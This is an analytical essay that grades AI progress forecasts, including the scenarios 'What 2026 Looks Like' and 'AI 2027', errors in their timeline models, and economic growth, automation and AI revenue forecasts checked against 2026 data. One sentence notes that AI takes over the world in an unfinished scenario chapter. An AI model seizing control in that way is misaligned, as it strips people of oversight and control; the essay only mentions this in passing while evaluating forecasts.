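Other objections concern the AI itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, agrees with sceptics that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, an index built from benchmarks may also overstate how much more useful models have become to researchers.

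People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI labour could become abundant enough to change the calculation. The chips used to train an AI could afterwards run an enormous number of copies of it. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which a company trains human-level AI with 10³² FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of that computing power to run AI researchers:

10³² FLOP ÷ 10⁷ seconds × 0.1 ÷ 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each = 100 million researchers

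If doubling the efficiency of AI software then took four million researcher-years, this workforce of 100 million could do it in about two weeks. The example assumes that all the researchers can work in parallel without waiting for experiments, which sceptics deny.

To see how much this disagreement matters, suppose AI does all the research, a company's computing power stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers. With Davidson's exponent of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.74 times as much research as the one before. If only labour matters, twice the workforce does research twice as fast, so each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last and progress accelerates. If experiments matter as much as they do in Greenblatt's formula, twice the workforce does research only 1.46 times as fast, so each doubling takes 19% longer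 and progress slows down.

The calculation shows that fairly small changes in two uncertain exponents can turn an explosion into a slowdown. Neither result is a forecast, because AI researchers may get better as well as more numerous, for example by choosing more informative experiments, and companies will probably keep buying chips.

METR's study offers some support for a fast takeoff. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR reached this conclusion. A year of faster progress also wouldn't show what happens once AI does nearly all the research, when anything AI still can't speed up would matter most.

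### Measured inputs and judgements

Researchers have measured the growth rates in these models much better than the feedback.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in physical training compute | About 5-fold a year | Measurements, with estimates for secret models |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | About 3- to 6-fold a year | Measurements that depend on the level of ability tested |
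| Anthropic's pace since October 2025 | 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate | Benchmark scores, analysed in different ways |
| AI's share of Anthropic's speed-up | About 80% | METR's judgement of mostly unpublished evidence |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | A fit to poor data on past spending |
| Strength of bottlenecks (ρ) | −0.5 | Davidson's judgement, from other parts of the economy |
| Gap between 20% and 100% automation | 1 to 8 orders of magnitude | Davidson's judgement |
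| Uplift at the Automated Coder | 20 times | Kokotajlo's judgement |

The value of ρ has a particularly large effect. If AI automates half of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is 8 times with Davidson's value of −0.5, 4 times with −1 and 32 times with −0.25. His evidence comes from economies in which machines replaced some kinds of human labour, none of which had millions of AI systems doing research.

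The share of research that AI can do is becoming easier to measure. Anthropic has published a graph of how the proportion of its research tasks at each level of automation has changed, and Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from it to get a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. In November, OpenAI published data on how its agents perform on its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Because results vary so much between kinds of task, the automated share depends heavily on how each kind is weighted, and a company could automate most of its tasks while the hardest ones still limit how fast its research progresses.

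## Scenarios with dated numbers: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

The forecasters who built the AI Futures Model also write scenarios. A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all 35 are right is about 0.04%. Scenarios also rarely come with probabilities, so nobody can give them a Brier score. But if a scenario includes dates and figures, a grader can count how many of its claims came true, or work out whether events are moving faster or slower than in the scenario.

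### The story from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then the most plausible 2023 given that 2022, and so on to 2026. He wanted to avoid starting from an ending and arranging events to reach it, as he thought most writers do.

| Year | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
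| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that are fun but erratic | ChatGPT came out in November |
| 2023 | Hype is "insane", and the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | Broadly right, with training runs of $100 million or more |
| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; hype fades; new factories ease the chip shortage; AI propaganda spreads | The compute figure was close, but hype grew, the shortage got worse and propaganda had less effect than he feared |
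| 2025 | AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation; developers let models work for longer instead of making them bigger | AI played Diplomacy well in 2022; developers did let models work for longer |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious work; hundreds of millions of people use chatbots; world economic growth has not sped up; the internet splits into political territories | Mostly right, except for the split |

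Astral Codex Ten joked that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. One was that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about two years earlier than in "What 2026 Looks Like".

The forum post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a more careful count for the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
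| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The post's summary gives 8 and 6 for the last two totals, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's forecast builds on guesses about the year before. Technical claims did better than claims about society.

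The grader spent only about an hour on the scores, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader also had no good baseline. They compared the results with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's, but acknowledged that this was unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

Kokotajlo assessed his own predictions in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. He had also expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. Playing most video games would have required models to process huge numbers of images, and he said he should have worked out whether that would be worthwhile.

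Kokotajlo's biggest miss was on propaganda. In the story, political groups use AI to censor and persuade, and by 2026 American conservatives have their own email, payment and news systems. He told Collier that he was probably wrong, but that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run fake accounts don't publish their results. That may be true, but we can't count the forecast as correct if nobody can measure the effect.

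### Why 2027 was not the authors' median

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within the year.

AI 2027 is named after the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and the chance that the event happens after 2027 or never is 70%. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

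Readers of *AI 2027* could easily miss the distinction between mode and median, because the title contained a single year and the front page described the scenario as "our best guess". MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published the same month as the scenario, had a section headed "Mode ≠ Median", but Kokotajlo and colleagues did not add a similar note to the front page until November 2025.

The difference affects what counts as a good result, because people whose scenario runs faster than their own median forecast should expect events to fall behind it. The scenario's date of March 2027 was 23 months after publication, and Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was about 39 months after. His median therefore implied that events would move at about 59% of the scenario's speed (23 ÷ 39), and Lifland's implied about 37%.

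### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo measured this speed in February 2026 with a pace multiplier:

pace = rate of real progress ÷ rate in the scenario

When a level has been reached both in the scenario and in reality, the pace is the time it took in the scenario divided by the time it actually took. For example, the leading company in *AI 2027* reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. The pace was therefore between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the exact days. The authors calculated 0.44.

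| Measure | Comparison with *AI 2027* | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85% | Far behind |
| 80% time horizon | Depends on which of two curves represents the scenario | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Computing power | Mostly as described, except perhaps the largest training run | About 1 |
| Uplift in AI software research | Lower than described | 0.17 |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion about four months late | 0.44 |
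| Revenue of the leading company | About $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion | Slightly above 1 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed that no training run had used substantially more compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's late-2025 model takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, eight times as much as Grok 4, which had the largest training run Epoch AI lists.

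Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but nearly half of that weight went to computing power, which was the subject of seven predictions and was mostly on pace. They preferred to weight by category, even though it made their scenario look less accurate, because they were most unsure about how capable AI would become with a given amount of compute.

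Dividing the scenario's dates by the pace gives new dates. The takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts from about 21 to 33 months after publication:

start: 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

end: 33 ÷ 0.65 = 51 months, or July 2029

The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. They used the AI Futures Model to account for this and projected a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### An outside view of the grading

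Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work and had to estimate some of the outcomes. The blog Second Thoughts argued in 2026 that the 65% score was too generous because it relied heavily on benchmarks and data centres. The blog considered the most important part of the scenario to be how much AI speeds up its own development, which scored only 17%.

Both authors replied in the comments. Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, which shifted the whole line down without much changing its slope. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scenario predicted that uplift would rise from 1.20 to 1.40, and the authors later estimate that it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. Measured from the original starting point, uplift has risen by 0.04 of the expected 0.20, a pace of 20%. Measured from the corrected one, it has risen by 0.19, a pace of 95%. Lifland wrote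 that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a pace of 83%, but this seems to be a slip, since he was also explaining why the number was so low.

The reply is fair about the rate of progress, but the mistake still matters because, if AI was helping researchers less than the authors thought when they wrote the scenario, the feedback loop started from a lower point.

Second Thoughts added corrections to the post but kept a broader objection that AI companies' revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, yet low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. Lifland also said company value had caught up and was close to the $1 trillion the scenario gave for April 2026. A reader pointed out that this depended on prices in private share trading, and put OpenAI's value at $852 billion.

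FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed the most cautious forecast to the original project, also checked the story after a year. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) lists events that resemble the story. In the scenario, training an AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had become very good at finding security flaws as a side effect of general improvements, and gave access to only about 40 organisations.

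Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government removes people at OpenBrain whom it suspects of sympathising with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but OpenBrain works closely with the government, while Anthropic was publicly fighting it. Anyone who looks for resemblances in a long story will find some, which is also how Kurzweil rated his own predictions so highly. FutureSearch did note one clear difference, that China had played a much smaller part than in the story. FutureSearch moved its own median forecast for the superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

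### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

The estimates rose during 2026. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was more like 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at about 70–90%. If the first two estimates cover the 9 months to the end of 2025 and the 15 months to July 2026, the pace in the first half of 2026 was about 90%:

(15 × 0.75 − 9 × 0.65) ÷ 6 = 0.90

In November, Lifland and colleagues said the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's study of Anthropic came five months earlier than in the scenario. November was 19 months after publication, and the scenario reached that speed-up after 24, so progress on this measure was about 1.26 times as fast as in the scenario (24 ÷ 19).

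AI progress can be behind schedule on most measures and ahead on this one because the speed-up factor describes how fast AI is improving now. The pace multiplier averages everything since April 2025, so a slow first year keeps it low even after progress speeds up.

The measures also track different steps in a causal chain. A company can be worth less than its fictional counterpart, or train with less compute, and still get more research help from its AI if its models are especially good at research. *AI 2027* assumed a particular relationship between benchmark scores, money and research speed, which may be wrong.

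Measurement error could also explain much of the gap. AI's contribution to research was the measure furthest behind in February and the one furthest ahead nine months later. The two figures cover slightly different things, one software research and the other overall progress, but such a large swing is still a reason for caution. If AI's contribution were near the low end of METR's range, a factor of about 1.2, the claim of being five months ahead would probably be wrong.

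### The model behind the date

The authors supported the scenario with a model of when the superhuman coder would arrive. Its simpler version extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes until it reached the length the forecaster thought necessary, which was ten years for Lifland. The first doubling took 4.5 months. In roughly 40–45% of the simulations, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time for n doublings was then:

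4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years requires about 16 doublings. These would take 73 months at a constant rate, but only 37 with the shrinking doubling times, even before accounting for AI speeding up research.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. However many doublings are added, their total time never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon reaches infinity on a fixed date whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median of 2035. titotal also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months.

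The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defended the curve. It argued that a time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, which an ordinary exponential curve can never reach. The project now thought it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. The argument supports some acceleration before AI surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't support the figure of 10% per doubling or show that the acceleration had begun by 2025.

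titotal also found a plain error by running the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its normal speed, although the multiplier was supposed to be 1 when AI gave no help. The code moved smoothly from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, when it should have done this with the parts above 1:

halfway, as published: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

halfway, as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

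The model overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, so it put the coder's arrival too early. Fixing this error moved the median nine months later. This fix and other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and said such revisions were normal in a young field.

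A separate mistake affected the best-known graph, which showed time horizons rising along the scenario's path. Each doubling of the horizon was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, so the curve rose too quickly in 2025. The grading therefore gives the time horizon two scores. Progress was slightly ahead of a typical modeled path that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph.

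titotal had called it a "false graph" before anyone found the coding mistake, because the curve didn't come from the model at all. Alexander and Kokotajlo had nevertheless compared new results with it in public. The AI Futures Project apologised, and said Lifland had meant to use a real path from the model but ran out of time. It added that the correct path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked like stronger support for the forecast.

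The more complicated version of the model had a similar problem. Its write-up showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the test of research engineering, but the code instead used dates the forecasters had chosen. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their choices, and they later dropped this part of the model. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. The errors were significant even by a looser standard, since correcting them moved the forecast date by more than two years.

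### What a mostly correct story says about its model

The corrected model gave later dates than AI 2027, but events in 2026 moved closer to the scenario's pace. A scenario can be fairly accurate even when the calculations behind it are wrong, and What 2026 Looks Like, from 2021, is an even clearer example. Kokotajlo described the AI of 2025 fairly well, although he assumed that better algorithms would cut the compute needed to train a large model only tenfold between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI's estimate implies a cut of about 243-fold.

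A correct forecast is also weak evidence for the view behind it if the same events were likely under other views. In a later note on *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo said that his median had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI took over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He thought many readers who expected to wait more than 20 years had found the published chapters plausible without realising where they led. If the published events had a probability of 60% under his view and 50% under the slower view, seeing them happen should multiply the odds in favour of his view by only 1.2.

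Second Thoughts made the same point about *AI 2027*, whose early chapters fit both an explosive takeoff and a much slower one. Lifland replied that some evidence would distinguish the two in advance, but people would have to look for it carefully. The speed-up in AI research is the most relevant evidence so far, because the rest of the story depends on that speed-up continuing to grow. Kokotajlo told Collier that the success of his 2021 forecast should count for something, but that *AI 2027* covers more technological change in less time, including AI that keeps learning after its release, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

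## Predicting growth, jobs and revenue

*AI 2027* is mostly about events inside AI companies. Other forecasters have predicted how new technology will affect economic growth and jobs, and anyone can check their forecasts against official statistics.

### Extending the acceleration of growth

The world economy grew much faster in the twentieth century than in the Middle Ages, so some forecasters extend this acceleration rather than the current growth rate. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues did this with the world's population, apparently tongue in cheek, as Roodman (2020) recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

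Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. These are the figures from the version he preferred, as revised in 2000:

| Growth mode | World output doubles every | Faster than the previous mode by |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
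| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |

If the next growth mode speeds growth up by a factor similar to earlier ones, output will double about every two weeks. Hanson's date for the start of that mode depends on how long he assumes a mode lasts. If each mode multiplies output by a similar amount, the next should have begun in 1976 or 1996, or will begin in 2072. Counting only the growth after a mode becomes dominant gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. With only two or three past transitions, he had no good way to choose among these dates.

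The next mode may be decades away, but the model also describes the present one. In the model, industry overtakes farming as the main source of growth in 2020, when the growth rate should be midway between the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. When Hanson fitted the model only to data up to 1900, the overtaking date moved to 2060. He concluded that the model's dates were less reliable than its growth rates, but the predicted growth rate has also been too high.

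Roodman fitted a single process to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. In his model, a larger economy tends to grow faster because it can put more effort into finding new ideas, which everyone can then use. Random shocks represent events such as the Black Death. Without the shocks, his published curve is roughly:

world output ∝ 1 ÷ (2047 − year)^1.8

yearly growth rate = 1.8 ÷ (2047 − year)

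In Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in 2047, which is also the median year in his simulations, with a 95% range from 2031 to 2063. Roodman took this as a sign that growth is unstable and might explode or collapse. He did not expect output to become infinite, partly because real inventions take time to spread.

For 2026 the formula gives growth of about 8.6% a year, while the world economy is growing at roughly 3%. Roodman had already found that growth since 1990 was slower than his model predicted, and nineteenth-century growth was faster. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought the long recent period of steady growth should delay any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

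Population may explain the difference. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Now people in most of the world have fewer children as they get richer, so this feedback has weakened. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that models based on this feedback are consistent with steady growth since 1880. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* argues that AI could restart the acceleration if it can replace human workers, because companies can build more machines whenever output grows. In that case, the slow growth of recent decades is weak evidence about growth after AI can do most work.

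### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity, which he defined as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the work that computers can't do eventually limits growth. If it is above 1, computers do a growing share of production and help produce more computers, so growth accelerates. In one example, with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years.

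He derived six tests from this model. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them and adds other measures.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not included |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but 20% growth is about a century away | Strong evidence |
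| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Not included |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Yes, but over a century away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Statistics are missing rapid productivity growth | No | Not included |

Nordhaus got his date by extending the trend in capital's share of income. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when that share reaches 80%. The share was about 40% and rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, so reaching 80% would take about 85 years.

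In the tracker, a share that keeps rising at its old rate will eventually count as "strong evidence", because the Stanford researchers compare each measure with a range centred on its 2010 level. They see "no decisive evidence of transformation", and six of their 12 measures are neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This fits the trend in capital's share, but that share was rising long before language models existed.

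All these measures describe economic results, so they can show that a singularity has not begun, but not how close AI is to being able to cause one.

### The 47% of jobs

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, which became one of the best-known figures on the subject. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 of 702 occupations, chosen because Frey and Osborne felt most confident about them. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

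They then took nine scores for every occupation from O*NET, a US government database. The scores covered such things as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned how the scores related to the 70 labels and calculated a probability for each occupation:

probability that an occupation is automatable = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

The algorithm calculates the number f from the nine scores. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk and employed about 47% of workers.

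Frey and Osborne's figure was therefore the share of people in occupations that machines could probably do, not a forecast of job losses. Their method did not account for whether machines would cost less than workers or what new jobs might appear. ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) nevertheless treated the figure as a forecast of job losses and replied that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. That growth is good evidence against mass unemployment, but it doesn't test whether Frey and Osborne identified the right occupations.

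Comparing occupations is a better test, and the ranking does fairly well on it. An OECD study of 21 countries, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, found that over about a decade employment grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, from the EU agency Cedefop, found that employment fell by an average of only 2% over five years in occupations labelled fully automatable. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that high-risk occupations in the United States did worse than low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024, although wages rose in both. However, economists already expected computers to replace routine office and factory work, so a simpler rule based on that expectation might have done as well.

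Frey and Osborne were less successful at predicting which tasks would be hard for AI. They thought jobs requiring creativity, social skills or complex handling of objects would be safe for a decade or two. By 2025, data on how people used Microsoft's Copilot assistant suggested that AI was especially useful for writing, editing and programming. Broady and colleagues nevertheless found that employment grew in the occupations where AI was most useful. Their data end in 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at leading laboratories, so later figures may show programmers' jobs to be less secure.

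### Building AI and using it

Axios reported in November 2026 that US output had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, helped by investment in AI and by consumer spending. According to HRD America, unemployment was 4.0% in November, though the number of jobs fell by 6,000.

Building data centres raises output even if nobody uses them productively. The effect of using AI should appear in productivity, or output per hour worked. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average, and told Fortune (2026) that AI was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase". The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put the figure at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading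 the Data* compares the recent pattern to 2009 rather than to the 1990s boom. In 2009, productivity rose because hours worked fell faster than output.

Newer data do not show productivity growth speeding up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. Brynjolfsson had warned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

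| | Building data centres | Using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | About 0.3% added to US GDP | No clear rise in productivity growth |
| Jobs | 319,000 more construction jobs than the earlier trend | 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI |

The 0.3% is Jason Furman's estimate from November 2026, and it rises to about 0.6% if the stock market boom is included. The Economist quotes Furman as saying that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, which is a much larger number. Imports probably explain most of the difference. Foreign-made chips count towards American investment, but they are subtracted when GDP is calculated because they were produced abroad.

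Both job figures come from Goldman Sachs, as Fortune reported in December. The layoffs run from May 2023 to October 2026 and average about 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers announced more than 83,000 job cuts in April 2026. The companies' explanations are hard to check. Some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may cut jobs to pay for AI investment rather than because AI can do the work. The total also excludes people whom companies never hire. Brynjolfsson found in his own research that AI was disproportionately affecting workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it.

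### Revenue grew faster than expected

AI companies' revenue has beaten most forecasts. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted only about half of the leading companies' actual combined revenue. Todd collected several forecasts for 2026. The figures below are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
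|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Todd: all leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

The reported revenue figures are less precise than they look. When a cloud company sells access to an AI model, the developer can count everything the customer pays or only its own share. Anthropic counts the full amount. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but Axios reported in October that this figure also counted partners' sales in full, and that the real figure was $20 billion lower. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI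 reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion a year, which is consistent with about $50 billion at the end of the quarter if revenue was growing during it.

The forecast in *AI 2027* was too low by either method, because OpenAI's $50 billion alone is more than $38 billion. The superforecasters' error is less certain. If partners keep the same share of Anthropic's sales as they seem to keep of OpenAI's, the two companies' combined revenue in September was:

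65 × (50 ÷ 70) + 50 = $96 billion

That is still just above $90 billion, but nobody outside the companies knows the right adjustment for Anthropic. If the July figure counted partners' sales in full, the total may have passed $90 billion later than July.

### Why the wider economy has changed so little

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026. Revenue could grow so fast without changing the economy partly because it started very small. Even with partners' sales counted in full, the two companies' combined September revenue of $135 billion is less than 0.5% of US output, and some of it comes from other countries.

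Adoption is also slow. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work was done with AI's help at the end of 2025. If AI saved a fifth of the time on that work, it would save only about 1.1% of all working time, spread over several years. Companies may have to retrain staff and reorganise before they can save more.

Slower tasks also limit the gains from speeding up others. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it. In Nordhaus's terms, this corresponds to an elasticity below 1, where rapid improvement in one kind of work makes less and less difference to the total.

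Statistics can also record gains late or miss them. Time spent reorganising a company counts as a cost now, while the benefits come later, and free or better services may not show up in GDP at all. But when Nordhaus looked for hidden gains from computers up to 2014, he found no broad acceleration in the industries that used them.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If slow adoption is the main problem, productivity should rise over the next few years even if AI stops improving. If a few difficult tasks are the main problem, large gains won't come until AI can do those tasks too.

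### Forecasts that leave out the delay

Several models assume that advances in AI capability quickly raise economic output. Cotra's definition of transformative AI requires much faster economic growth, but her model estimates only when the necessary training run becomes affordable and assumes no net delay after that. Davidson's takeoff model estimates when organisations could readily automate tasks, not when they do. Both models could be right about what AI can do but several years too early about its effect on the economy.

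Models of explosive growth depend even more on this assumption. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises models by Davidson and by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which AI can do all human work, so labour disappears from the formula:

output = technology × capital^α

If α is exactly 1, twice as many machines produce twice as much. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually slows, and if it is higher, growth accelerates without limit. The criticism is a fair warning about the very long run, but if α is only slightly below 1, growth could still be extremely fast for a long time before it slows. For the next few years, it matters more whether AI can do all human work, including physical work. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he can expect explosive growth eventually without expecting it soon.

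*AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model depend much less on the wider economy. In both, AI first speeds up research inside the company that built it, where adoption should be fastest, so ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against them. But that research still requires money for chips. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. For now, then, its research depends on investors who expect much larger sales later.
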